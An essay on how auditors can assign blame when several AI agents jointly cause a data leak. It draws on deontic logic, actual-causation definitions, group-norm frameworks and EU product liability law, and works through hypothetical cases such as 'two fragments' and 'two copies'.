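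The designer can't close the gap by giving each agent a copy of the system norm, as Sergot's main example shows. Two agents stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If only one of them lifts, the table tips and the vase falls and breaks. A norm forbidding an agent to act in a way that makes the vase fall would not help it, since it may be unable to see the vase or predict what the other agent will do. Sergot says in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (2008) that agent norms are supposed to guide an agent's behaviour and form part of its implementation, so they have to refer to things the agent can perceive and do.

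He turns part of this into a formal requirement. If an agent acts in the same way in two transitions from the same state, its own colour must be the same in both, whatever the other agents do. He calls this the absence of "moral luck" and defends it as a practical condition for norms that guide agents, not as a principle of ethics. The contract logic's verdict on a robot that refuses to help with a lift would not meet this requirement, because the verdict depends on what the other robot does.

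### Four rooms

Craven's *Policies, Norms and Actions* gives a small example of the gap. A man and a woman move around four rooms arranged in a square, and the system norm is that they must not be alone together in a room. The designer first tries to ensure this by letting the man go anywhere except clockwise into the top-left room, and letting the woman enter any room that has no man in it.

Suppose the man is in the top-left room and the woman is in the bottom-right. He moves clockwise while she moves anticlockwise, so they end up alone together in the top-right room. Neither has broken a rule, because his rules let him enter that room and there was no man in it when she set out.

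The reverse can happen too, if we treat the designer's rules as norms that the agents could break. When the man moves clockwise into the top-left room while the woman is somewhere else, he is in breach and the system norm still holds. (In Craven's own version, software enforces the rules, so the man could not make this move at all.)

Craven counts 28 transitions that end in a forbidden state if the agents may do anything, and the designer's first rules remove only two. A revised set bars the man from any room the woman is in, and makes the woman stay where she is when the man is in the room diagonally opposite, so they cannot walk into the same room from two sides. That leaves five transitions, and in all five the system is already in a forbidden state and stays there. Craven then adds a duty to leave, after which no transition ends in a forbidden state. A similar duty would not help in "two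 fragments", because the recipient cannot forget who the customer is.

### Bringing something about unwittingly

Even if no agent broke a rule, it seems wrong to say that nobody broke the vase. Sergot says the two agents broke it collectively and unwittingly. "Unwitting" covers both acting inadvertently and being unaware, so the agents need not share a plan or even know of each other's existence.

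Let $[G]\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ holds in every possible transition from the same state in which all the members of group $G$ act as they actually did. If $Ag$ is the set of all agents, a non-empty group $G$ brings about $\varphi$ when

$$[G]\varphi \ \land \bigwedge_{x \in G} \neg\,[Ag \setminus \{x\}]\varphi$$

The first part requires that the group's actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever anyone else did. The rest requires that, for each member, the outcome might not have occurred if that member had acted differently and all the others had acted the same.

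The two agents' conduct together guarantees that the vase falls, and either agent could have prevented it. One agent's lifting alone does not guarantee the fall, since the other might have lifted too. A third agent that is in the room but cannot affect the table is not part of the group. Likewise, if the agents in "two fragments" release their data in the same transition, the pair brought about the identification, and neither agent did so alone.

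In the earlier example, three agents each release a different fragment, and any two fragments identify the customer. If all three release, no single agent could have changed the outcome, so under this strict definition no group brought it about. Sergot's weaker definition requires only a smallest group whose conduct guaranteed an avoidable outcome. Under that definition, which is close to the NESS test, each of the three possible pairs brought about the identification. An auditor would probably want the weaker definition here, because the strict one attributes to no group something that three agents plainly did.

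Timing also affects the result, since the definition applies to one transition at a time. Suppose one agent released the postcode on Monday and another released the date of birth on Tuesday. The recipient already had the postcode by then, so the second agent guaranteed the identification by itself, and only that agent meets the definition. In a causal model with the equation $K = A \land B$ that covers both days, each agent has degree of responsibility 1. Sergot notes that colouring whole runs would be more precise than colouring single transitions, but leaves this to future work.

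Finding that a group brought about an outcome does not establish that it did wrong. Sergot's logic does not assume that the agents can reason. An auditor can use it to identify which agents to examine, but both agents still complied with their norms.

### Turning a group's norm into duties for its members

The company could have addressed a norm to the two agents as a group, such as "you must not identify a customer between you". This would still leave open what each agent had to do. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, argue that such a norm is incomplete until it specifies three sets of agents:

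- the *addressees*, to whom the norm applies
- the *actors*, who must do or refrain from doing something
- the *responsibles*, who see to it that the norm is upheld and can be sanctioned if it is not

The addressee of an obligation, the actor who must carry it out, and the agent responsible for it can be different. Children under 16 are both the addressees and the actors of the obligation to attend school, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company has a contract to move a piano and a specialist subcontractor moves it, the company is the addressee and is responsible, while the subcontractor is the actor.

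Aldewereld and colleagues distinguish three ways to act on a norm (each member separately, one representative, or the group together) and three ways to be responsible for it, which gives nine combinations. The table applies four of them to "two fragments".

| Who must act | Who is responsible | Example from Aldewereld and colleagues | Who would be to blame in "two fragments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | Each agent for its own part | Committee members must return their reviews by a deadline | Any agent that skipped its own check |
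| One representative | An appointed representative | A chairman is responsible for the minutes a secretary takes | The representative, even if another agent failed to check |
| The agents together | Each agent | Groups of more than three children may not enter a shop together | Both agents |
| The agents together | The group as a whole | A class must clean its room together or miss its break | The pair, with no individual shares |

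The children outside the shop are in much the same position as the two agents, since each may go in and they break the rule only if they go in together. But the children can count how many of them there are, whereas the agents may be unable to find out what each other has released. In that case, a norm of this kind would make both agents blameworthy for something neither could detect, which Sergot's conditions on agent norms are meant to prevent.

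Aldewereld and colleagues also point out that a responsible agent has to make sure the actors do their part, so it needs some way to influence them. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of an assignment that makes a vendor responsible for agents it cannot control. In "two fragments" the company assigned no such roles. None of the four verdicts follows from the norms in force, so the auditor would have to choose one.

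### Blaming whoever wrote the agents' norms

Neither agent is to blame on the deontic view, then, though both are on the causal view. Someone who wants to keep the link between blame and broken rules can look for a rule that binds somebody else, most obviously the company, which set the specification and gave the two agents their permissions. Only the company could have seen that the permissions did not guarantee that the specification would be met.

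This makes sense if the company has its own duty to give its agents norms that guarantee the specification is met as long as every agent follows them. In "two fragments", the company, as the designer, then breached that duty. On the causal view, the company can also be to blame, provided that the model includes a variable for its decision to permit both releases.

It also assigns blame to someone who can act on it. Craven's designer found the gap by checking every possible transition, without waiting for anyone to end up in the wrong room. Similarly, a company that writes permissions for two databases can ask what a recipient of data from both would know.

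It is hard to say how much to expect of the designer. Two people in four rooms can be arranged in only 16 ways, but a company's agents may release thousands of facts to recipients who hold data the company has never seen. Norms that guaranteed the specification in every such case might forbid nearly every release. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat norms as constraints that may be incomplete or no longer appropriate, and conclude that assessing their adequacy is a separate task that must continue as long as the norms are in use. On that view, the designer's duty is to keep looking for gaps with reasonable care, and a gap does not by itself show that the designer failed.

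Checking whether a postcode and a date of birth together identify a customer seems well within reasonable care. Both are ordinary personal details attached to the same order, and one query would show how many customers share the pair. The company would be much harder to blame if the recipient had identified the customer by combining the postcode with a photograph it had obtained elsewhere.

There may also be no single designer. If each vendor wrote the norms for its own agent and the company only connected the agents, each set of norms could be sensible for an agent working alone. The company would still have chosen the combination, but might not have known what either agent was allowed to release.

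### Adding a duty to check or coordinate

The company could instead give each agent a new duty to check what a recipient already has before releasing anything more. The next such failure would probably involve a breach, and the deontic view would then provide grounds for blaming an agent.

Such a duty works only when the releases happen one after the other. If both agents check at the same time, both find that the recipient has nothing, and both release. The woman in Craven's example had a duty of this kind, to enter only rooms with no man in them, and it did not stop her from meeting the man in the top-right room. The agents would need to coordinate, for instance by reserving a recipient before sending it anything or by routing every release through a single agent.

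Checking also distributes blame unevenly. In the Monday and Tuesday version, the agent that released the postcode would pass its check because the recipient had nothing yet. Only the second agent could break the rule, although the identification depended equally on both agents.

None of this is objectionable as a repair. But there are at least three problems with an auditor deciding afterward that the agents *should have* checked, and blaming them because they didn't.

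The vendors had no notice of the duty, even though the main reason for basing blame on rule violations was that agents would know their duties in advance. The norms expressly permitted each release, so a vendor that had read them carefully would have been misled about its duty.

The agents may also have been unable to comply. If neither had access to a record of the other's releases, a duty to consult that record would fail Sergot's condition that norms must refer to what an agent can perceive. The company could have provided one, which is a reason to reconsider the company's role in the failure.

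Finally, several duties would each have prevented the identification, so the auditor would choose which agent to blame by choosing which duty to apply. Under a ban on releasing postcodes, the auditor would blame the agent that released them. Under a ban on releasing dates of birth, the auditor would blame the other agent. If the agent that came second had a duty to check, the auditor would blame whichever agent happened to be slower.

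Software cannot be treated unfairly, but vendors can, and they have to answer for their agents and may have to pay. The charge of unfairness is weaker if the duty already existed in a more general form. Suppose a vendor's contract required it to take reasonable care that its agent did not help to identify customers. An auditor who found that the vendor should have asked what other agents were releasing would be applying an existing duty to new facts. But that finding would be against the vendor rather than the agent, and the auditor would need evidence of what a careful vendor could have known.

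The same test applies to the designer. The company's duty to write adequate norms may also have been unwritten, but the company can hardly claim to be surprised by it, since it wrote the specification that its permissions failed to secure.

### Accepting a failure without a culprit

Some failures may be nobody's fault. If the agents followed their norms and the designer took reasonable care, the auditor could report that the run failed the specification, that the failure depended on both releases, and that nobody was at fault. The company would still know what to fix, since withholding either fragment would prevent the failure. It could also explain the failure to the customer and pay compensation, because a company can answer for a failure without being to blame for it.

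Sometimes no one is to blame for a failure, and an auditor who refused ever to say so would end up inventing duties. But accepting this verdict as a general policy would give companies a bad incentive. The more finely a company divides a task among agents, the less each agent's norms need to mention the result, and the easier it is for every agent to comply while the system fails. A company could then avoid findings of breach by writing narrow norms. An auditor should therefore accept that no one is to blame only after examining how the company wrote and tested the agents' norms. In "two fragments", that examination would probably lead to a finding against the company.

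### Residual institutional responsibility

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to keep responsibility from disappearing in such cases. They consider tools that each pass a safety review but violate regulations when an agent combines them. They propose dividing responsibility among the human parties that developed, deployed or maintained the components, and assigning the rest to institutions.

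They start with the causal contribution of a party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ in a run $\tau$:

$$\kappa(p,\omega,\tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

Here $\tau_{-p}$ is the run as it would have gone with $p$'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised. A party's responsibility $\rho(p,\omega)$ is proportional to $\kappa$ if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. A party that made a foreseeable contribution must always get more than zero. Residual institutional responsibility is the remainder:

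$$\rho_{\text{inst}}(\omega) = 1 - \sum_p \rho(p,\omega) \ \geq\ 0$$

The "institutional layer" bears the remaining responsibility if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap through standards, certification, monitoring, incident response or compensation, but failed to.

If two vendors supplied the agents in "two fragments" and neither could have foreseen the identification, each vendor's share is zero and the remainder is 1. This is the case the proposal handles best, and it needs no measure of causal contribution because foreseeability alone settles the vendors' shares. But the proposal doesn't determine which institution should answer for the remainder, and if no institution had the authority and capacity to act, nobody bears it.

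The calculation is less satisfactory if both vendors should have foreseen the harm. Removing either vendor's decisions would have prevented the identification, so each has a causal contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to 2. The shares have to be smaller than the contributions, but the definition does not determine how much smaller. Shares of 1/2 each would leave nothing for the institutions, and shares of 1/10 each would leave them 4/5, but both divisions satisfy every condition. Hu and colleagues write that requiring everything to add up to 1 makes the proportions precise, but it does not, because the institutions' share can be whatever remains.

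The proposal also assumes that someone can measure $\kappa$. Hu and colleagues call it "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity" and suggest approximating it from execution traces, replays and controlled removal of components. In their own experiments, they instead trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail. The monitors did substantially better than chance on four benchmarks, but predicting that a run will fail does not show how much any party contributed to the failure.

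In one example from Hu and colleagues, a monitor gave a web-browsing agent a failure risk of 0.51 after a badly aimed search query. They trace the query to a tool developer who had not specified the limits of retrieval. That figure is the risk given what the agent had done so far. To find the developer's contribution, they would also need the risk in a run where the developer had specified those limits.

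## Requiring both a breach and a causal link

An auditor would have to blame the sender if causing the leak were enough for blame, and the logger if breaking a rule were enough. The auditor can avoid both results by blaming an agent for a failure only if it broke a rule and its breach was one of the causes. Two stories about people illustrate the possible combinations.

| | A cause of the accident | Not a cause |
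|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | Maintenance crew | Pilot, second driver |
| Broke no rule | First driver | The pilot's passengers |

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes the example of the pilot and the crew from the film *Flight*. The pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying an airliner, which goes into a dive. It turns out that the maintenance crew caused the dive by failing to replace a part they should have replaced, and that the pilot's conduct did not cause it. Datta and colleagues think the difference matters for punishment. A pilot who broke the rules might lose his licence, while people whose breach caused a fatal crash might go to prison for manslaughter.

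In an example from an appendix to the 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, two cars collide at a junction, both travelling below the speed limit. The second driver ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the accident, whereas the first would probably have avoided it by speeding. The first driver deserves more blame on a purely consequentialist view, which judges conduct by its results, but the second deserves more on a deontological view, because only the second broke the law.

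The joint test blames neither driver for the accident. That seems right for the first driver, who, like the sender, could have helped only by breaking a rule. It seems right for the second driver only because the example stipulates that nothing would have helped. On a real road, stopping at the sign usually would have helped, so an investigator should want good evidence before accepting that it would not have.

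The auditor has to check whether the breach itself helped to cause the failure. Suppose the sender also had a duty to file a receipt after each dispatch, and didn't. It would then have broken a rule and helped to cause the leak, but the missing receipt would not have contributed to the leak. An auditor who checked only whether the *agent* had done both would blame the sender for the wrong reason.

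### Program actions as causes

Datta and colleagues define the causal link precisely for security protocols, in which several programs run at once and exchange messages. Each agent has a prescribed program, which they call its norm, and an actual program, which may differ. The norm covers everything the agent should do, so even a trivial departure makes the agent a deviant.

The auditor starts with a log of the program steps that ran and the receiver of each message. The log ends in a violation, and the auditor looks for the steps that were enough to produce it.

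In the first phase, the auditor takes an opening stretch of each program's recorded steps, which may be empty for some programs. Call the whole collection $l$. It has to guarantee the violation:

$$\text{for every possible run } t':\quad l \leq_p \log(t') \;\Rightarrow\; t' \text{ is a violation}$$

The condition $l \leq_p \log(t')$ means that in the run $t'$ every program did at least what $l$ records for it, in the same order and with the same message exchanges. Steps by programs that were not communicating may occur in a different order. The collection $l$ must also be minimal, meaning that no shorter one guarantees the violation.

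This minimal prefix still contains everything its programs did before the decisive step, including irrelevant steps. In the second phase, the auditor replaces some steps with dummies, which return an arbitrary value and let the program continue. If the violation still occurs whatever values the dummies return, the replaced steps were only "progress enablers", and the auditor removes them. A minimal set of steps that still guarantees the violation is an actual cause. Datta and colleagues call the set of agents that took those steps a program cause.

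In a small example, a program sets $x$ to 1, $y$ to 2 and $z$ to 3, and then sends $x$, although a rule forbids sending the value 1. The minimal prefix contains all four steps, but the cause contains only the first and the last, because the program would have broken the rule whatever the values of $y$ and $z$.

This is a test of sufficiency, like the NESS test, so it can handle overdetermination. To use it on agents built on language models, an auditor would also have to hold fixed the text each agent produced, because the same step might produce a harmless answer in another run, and the prefix would then no longer guarantee the outcome.

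### Three dishonest notaries

The main example in Datta and colleagues is a stolen password. To log in to a server, a user needs the server's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the server can read. The user asks three notaries whether a key is genuine and accepts the key if at least two confirm it.

An adversary intercepts the user's request and replies with its own key. All three notaries falsely confirm that the key belongs to the server. The user encrypts the password with this key, and the adversary decrypts the password and logs in to the user's account. This violates the rule that only the owner of an account may access it. Meanwhile, a second user, who should have written only to a third user, also exchanges messages with the server.

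The first phase removes the third user, whose messages played no part in the events leading to the login. It keeps the second user's exchange with the server, because the server's program went through that exchange before granting access. The second phase removes the exchange, since its content made no difference.

The notaries are the interesting part. The user's program waits for all three replies before it continues, so all three belong to the minimal prefix. But two false confirmations already make a majority. The auditor can replace any one notary's reply with a dummy and the adversary still gets in, whereas replacing two would remove the guarantee. There are three ways to choose the notary whose reply doesn't matter, so there are three independent causes:

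- adversary, user, server, notary 1 and notary 2
- adversary, user, server, notary 1 and notary 3
- adversary, user, server, notary 2 and notary 3

Each notary belongs to two of the three causes, so none can avoid blame by pointing out that the other two would have been enough. Under the but-for test, all three would avoid blame, because correcting any one notary would still leave a false majority.

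### From causes to culprits

The user is part of each of these causes even though it followed its norm exactly. Datta and colleagues accept this because they treat cause and blame as separate questions. To get from cause to blame, the auditor first removes every agent that followed its norm.

Removing the server from the causes takes a second filter. The server deviated from its norm by answering the second user, but it contributed to the theft only through steps that its norm prescribed, such as checking the password and granting access. Datta and colleagues call such an agent a harmless deviant, defined formally as an agent that deviated but whose steps in the cause form an opening part of its prescribed program. After both filters, each cause contains only the adversary and two notaries. The second filter may miss some harmless deviants, and Datta and colleagues say that an accurate account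 of blame would also have to include intention, knowledge and foreseeability.

They prove that their method always finds at least one cause if the violated rule meets two conditions. It must be a safety property, meaning that some finite prefix of the run already makes the violation final. It must also not depend on the order of steps by agents that were not communicating. In the proof, they take the prefix that made the violation final and record what each program did in it. Any other run that contains those steps can differ only in ways that don't matter to the rule, so it also violates the rule. If the second phase can't remove anything, the whole prefix is the cause.

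The ban on leaking customer records meets both conditions, since nobody can take back a record once it has left the company. A rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation is not a safety property, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem guarantees that there is a cause, but not that any agent is to blame. In "two fragments" the two releases together are a cause, but the filters then remove both agents because both followed their norms. Datta and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that no violation be possible if every agent follows its norm, which they treat as a test of whether the norms are reasonable. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), an earlier version of the work, included this requirement in the definition of a cause, so the identification in "two fragments" would have had no cause. The later version is better for an auditor, who can still report what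 led to the identification and add that the norms failed the test.

The method handles omissions poorly because its causes consist of steps that agents took. In the leak, the redactor and the reviewer each passed the file on, and those steps would be in the log. But if files went out automatically unless the reviewer stopped them, a reviewer that did nothing would have no steps in the log, so it could not be part of any cause. The maintenance crew's failure was also an omission, so the definition would cover them only if they had also done something, such as signing the aircraft off as ready.

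### Replacing a breach with correct behaviour

Gregor Gössler, Daniel Le Métayer and their colleagues approached the problem from liability for faulty components. In *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet (2010) point out that liability requires evidence of both a fault and a causal relation between the fault and the damage, and that the causal relation is especially hard to establish when there were several faults. In *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, Gössler and Le Métayer (2015) examine a single trace and consider what the outcome would have been if a given component had behaved correctly.

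*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives an example with three processes that share a resource and must not use it at the same time. The first must start within one unit of time, the second between times 3 and 4, and the third no earlier than time 7. In the recorded run, the second starts at time 2, while the first is still using the resource. The third starts at time 6, when the resource is free. The second and third processes both broke their schedules, but only the second's breach led to the clash.

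An auditor can't show this by correcting only the second process's trace. The resource's trace would still record an access at time 2, and no real run could produce that combination. The same problem arises in the leak. If the redactor had done its job, the reviewer would have received a different file, so the reviewer's recorded response to the unredacted file is no longer relevant.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei therefore cut each suspect's trace where it first departs from its specification, and cut the other traces wherever the suspects' breaches could have affected them. They then consider every continuation of the run in which the suspects behave correctly. If the violation occurs in none of these runs, the suspects' breaches caused it.

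Unlike the method of Datta and colleagues, this one handles omissions easily, because the auditor replaces what an agent did or failed to do with what it should have done. It also isolates the breach from the rest of the agent's conduct. Suppose a driver doing 60 in a 50 zone hits a pedestrian. His speed was a cause of the accident if he would have missed the pedestrian at 10, but exceeding the limit was not a cause if he would still have hit him at 50.

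Under this method, the redactor and the reviewer are to blame for the leak. Correcting the logger would not prevent it, and the sender committed no breach. In "two copies", correcting either agent alone still leaves a leak, so neither is a cause by itself, but correcting both prevents it. Gössler and Aştefănoaei allow the auditor to correct several components together, partly to help assess the liability of a supplier responsible for more than one. The auditor can therefore make a finding against a vendor that supplied both copies, but if two vendors supplied one each, the finding applies only to the pair.

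*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) establishes the link with less work, by tracing violated assumptions back to their source. In its example, each of three components has a guarantee about its output that applies if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The system's output is 3 when it should be at most 2. The third component failed to meet its guarantee, but it is not responsible because the guarantee assumed an input of at most 5 and the component received 7. The second component supplied that input, and it is responsible because its output was guaranteed to be at most 3 and its own assumptions held.

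This search doesn't require the auditor to work out what would have happened otherwise. But the same search might well stop too early if the auditor applied it to the leak. It would start from the sender and go back to the reviewer, which let through a file it had promised to block. If the reviewer's contract assumed only that files were readable, that assumption held, and the search would end at the reviewer without reaching the redactor.

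### Deviations that are enough for a violation

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, define misbehaviour as a deviation from the protocol that causes a security violation, so the definition itself requires both a breach and a causal link. Their reason is practical, because one dishonest party can secretly pass information to another, and no judge can therefore hope to identify everyone who deviated. However, a well-designed protocol can force parties to leave evidence if their deviations cause a violation.

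In their definition, the deviation of a set of parties $S$ is a cause if:

- a violation occurred, and the parties in $S$ deviated
- the same violation would still have occurred if every other deviating party had behaved honestly
- no smaller set meets these two conditions

If A and B reveal a secret together, they are a joint cause because neither could have revealed it alone. If A and C reveal a different secret together in another session, they are a second, independent cause. Only the fact that an agent deviated matters, so a reviewer that did nothing when it should have acted can be part of a cause.

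One of their examples resembles the leak. A hospital lets doctors request the records of other doctors' patients, because blocking such requests could be dangerous in an emergency, but it logs every request. An attacker controls three doctors. Two of them each make an improper request, and each is an independent cause of a violation. The third never signed a request and is not a cause.

Suppose a doctor can also make a request with the approval of the chief of medicine, and the two collude to do so improperly. Intuitively, both are to blame. But the doctor could have made the same request alone by the ordinary route, so the doctor's deviation is enough by itself, and the definition excludes the chief from the cause. Künnemann and colleagues give the natural reply, "But that is not what happened!" To account for this objection, they consider only alternative runs in which the hospital's trusted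 monitor follows the same path through its program as in the actual run. The chief is then part of the cause again.

An auditor of the four agents would need the same restriction if the redactor had its own way to send files out but didn't use it. Otherwise, someone could defend the reviewer by arguing that the redactor might have leaked the record without the reviewer.

### Verdicts on the leak

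The table applies the joint test to all three versions of the leak. An agent counts as a Halpern-Pearl cause if its act is a cause or part of one.

| Version | Agent | Breach? | But-for cause? | Halpern-Pearl cause? | To blame under the joint test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Redactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Sender | No | Yes | Yes | No |
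| | Logger | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Two copies" | Each agent | Yes | No | Yes | Only with Halpern-Pearl causation |
| "Two fragments" | Each agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the main case, the joint test gives the answer most people would want. The redactor and the reviewer are to blame for the leak, and the logger is to blame only for its own separate failure. The test clears the sender, with or without a preview of the file, because the sender followed its instruction.

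The choice of causal test matters most in "two copies". Under the but-for test, neither agent's breach counts as a cause, because the other's would have been enough to produce the outcome. Both agents therefore escape blame for the outcome that the prohibition they broke was meant to prevent. Where breaches can overlap, an auditor should not use the but-for test as the causal part of the joint test.

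Someone who wants to keep the but-for test could describe the harm more precisely. Künnemann and colleagues report that criminal lawyers do this in cases like Pamela's, where a shot kills someone already poisoned. Without the shot, the victim would still have died, but not *of a gunshot*. Similarly, the first agent's copy would not have left the company if the first agent had not sent it. This works for the two copies because each was sent separately, but it doesn't work for the three notaries, who together produced a single false majority and a single break-in.

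Under the definition of Künnemann and colleagues, the same agents are to blame as under the joint test with Halpern-Pearl causation, but they are grouped differently. In the main case, the redactor and the reviewer are one joint cause, because a diligent reviewer would have caught the redactor's failure and a diligent redactor would have left no failure to catch. In "two copies", each agent is a complete cause by itself. Halpern's 2015 definition reverses this, with separate causes in the main case and a joint cause in "two copies". Both groupings are useful, because Halpern's shows which corrections would have prevented the leak and Künnemann and colleagues' shows which breaches were enough to produce it.

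The joint test makes blame depend partly on luck again, which blaming agents for breaches alone was supposed to avoid. A reviewer is to blame for a leak only if a file it missed gets out. Datta and colleagues suggest graded penalties, which are a reasonable response. The auditor can record every breach but blame an agent for the leak only if that agent's breach led to it.

The joint test assigns no blame in "two fragments", and refining its causal half could not change that. Datta and colleagues set such cases aside, as do the other researchers. Gössler and Aştefănoaei assume that the system fails only if some component breaks its specification. Künnemann and colleagues assume that every violation has a party whose deviation caused it.

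Somebody may still have to answer for the identification. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that obligation. His example is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him.

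Kiener's condition requires a causal link and a duty, but not a breach. If the company had a duty to protect its customers, and its decision to permit both releases helped cause the identification, it owes the customer an explanation even if it wasn't careless. The condition is harder to apply to the sender's vendor, because guarding against leaks was never the sender's job.

### Breach and causation in liability law

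The law has long required claimants to prove breach and causation separately, for example in negligence cases. Article 10 of the European Union's revised product liability directive has the same structure, with a defect in place of a breach. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

A defect differs from a breach by an agent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent that kept all its norms could therefore still be defective if it was foreseeably dangerous in combination with another, as in "two fragments". However, the maker of a defective component has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the whole product or to instructions from that product's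 manufacturer. A vendor that built its sender to another firm's instructions might rely on that defence.

An outsider can find it very hard to prove both elements, and the directive allows courts to presume either one. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk in question, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. They must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".

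The claimant may also find proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant then shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two the claimant cannot prove, or both. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Courts were moving in this direction before the directive. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions about defect and causation in vaccine cases, even without scientific consensus.

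An auditor applying the joint test could sensibly follow the presumption about typical damage. A reviewer's failure to block unredacted files typically leads to a leak, so the auditor could presume that such a failure contributed to the leak. A missing time of dispatch doesn't typically lead to leaks, so the auditor would not presume that the logger's omission contributed. The presumption would sometimes be wrong, for example if the reviewer had blocked the file that leaked and missed a different one. The reviewer's vendor could then rebut it by producing the record of the block, which the vendor could find more easily than the auditor could.

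The directive also provides for joint and several liability, and a firm can't reduce its liability to the claimant by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. So the redactor's vendor couldn't lower what it owes the claimant by blaming the reviewer.

The directive would probably not cover the leak itself. It provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Disclosing a record does not destroy or corrupt it, so a customer who suffered no other harm would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law.

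A correction published in May 2026 set the directive's starting date at 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. The 1985 directive still applies to products that were on the market or in service before then, so for some years two agents in the same chain may fall under different rules of proof.

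## Letting norms decide which counterfactuals count

With the joint test, the auditor looks for causes and breaches separately, then combines the results. The auditor therefore records the sender as a cause of the leak but not as blameworthy. The auditor can also use norms earlier, to decide what counts as a cause, and then the sender does not count as one.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, argue that a causal model's equations are not enough to identify causes. In one of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim lives if the assassin holds back *or* the bodyguard adds the antidote, so the equation has the same form as $K = A \lor B$ in "two copies". The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, just as it counts each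 copy as a cause of the leak. Most people agree about the copies but not about the antidote, and no definition that uses only the equations can match both judgments.

### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds. A world here is an assignment of a value to every variable in the model, and $s \succeq s'$ means that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$. Some worlds may be incomparable. (Halpern's earlier version, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), gave each world a numerical rank, so the modeller had to compare every pair.)

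"Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The norms can be moral rules, laws or a company's policies. They can also be standards of proper functioning, such as how a car engine is supposed to work, so the ranking can apply to agents that have tasks but no moral duties.

An event $X = x$ then counts as a cause only if some permitted contingency satisfies two conditions:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{X=x',\,W=w} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

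The first condition is the familiar one, that the outcome would not have happened. The second, new condition is that the world in which it would not have happened, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a witness, must be at least as normal as the actual world. This follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones.

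The modeller compares two worlds variable by variable. The first is more normal if at least one variable has a more typical value there and none has a less typical one. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable, unless there is a reason to give one variable priority. This rules out the antidote as a cause. Its only witness is a world with poison in the coffee and no antidote. The poison is less typical than what actually happened, but the missing antidote is more typical, so the witness is incomparable with the actual world and doesn't count.

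The ranking has no effect on what would have happened in any of these worlds, which still depends on the equations alone.

Halpern and Hitchcock's account also allows degrees of causation, because one cause can have a more normal witness than another. They use this to explain a legal doctrine about intervening acts. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock rank malice as less normal than negligence, and negligence as less normal than carelessness. So the more normal witness is a world without Anne's negligence if Bob was careless, and a world without Bob's malice if he was malicious. In the malicious case, Anne's act is still a cause on their account, but a weaker one than Bob's.

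### The leak under a ranking by agent norms

Suppose the auditor ranks worlds by whether the agents kept their norms. The sender's act can count as a cause only if the auditor considers a world in which the sender held back a file that the reviewer had not blocked. Holding it back would have been a breach, and the sender committed none in the actual world, so the alternative world is not at least as normal as the actual one. The sender's act therefore doesn't count as a cause. The redactor's and reviewer's acts still do, because the worlds in which they do their jobs contain fewer breaches.

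Halpern applies the same restriction to degrees of responsibility, so that only contingencies at least as normal as the actual world count.

| Version | Agent | World in which the outcome depends on its act | At least as normal? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Redactor | It redacts the record | Yes | 1 |
| | Reviewer | It blocks the file | Yes | 1 |
| | Sender | It holds back an unblocked file | No | 0 |
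| | Logger | There is none | – | 0 |
| "Two copies" | Each agent | Neither agent sends the record | Yes | 1/2 |
| "Two fragments", agents may release | Each agent | It withholds its data | Yes | 1 |
| "Two fragments", agents must release | Each agent | It withholds its data | No | 0 |

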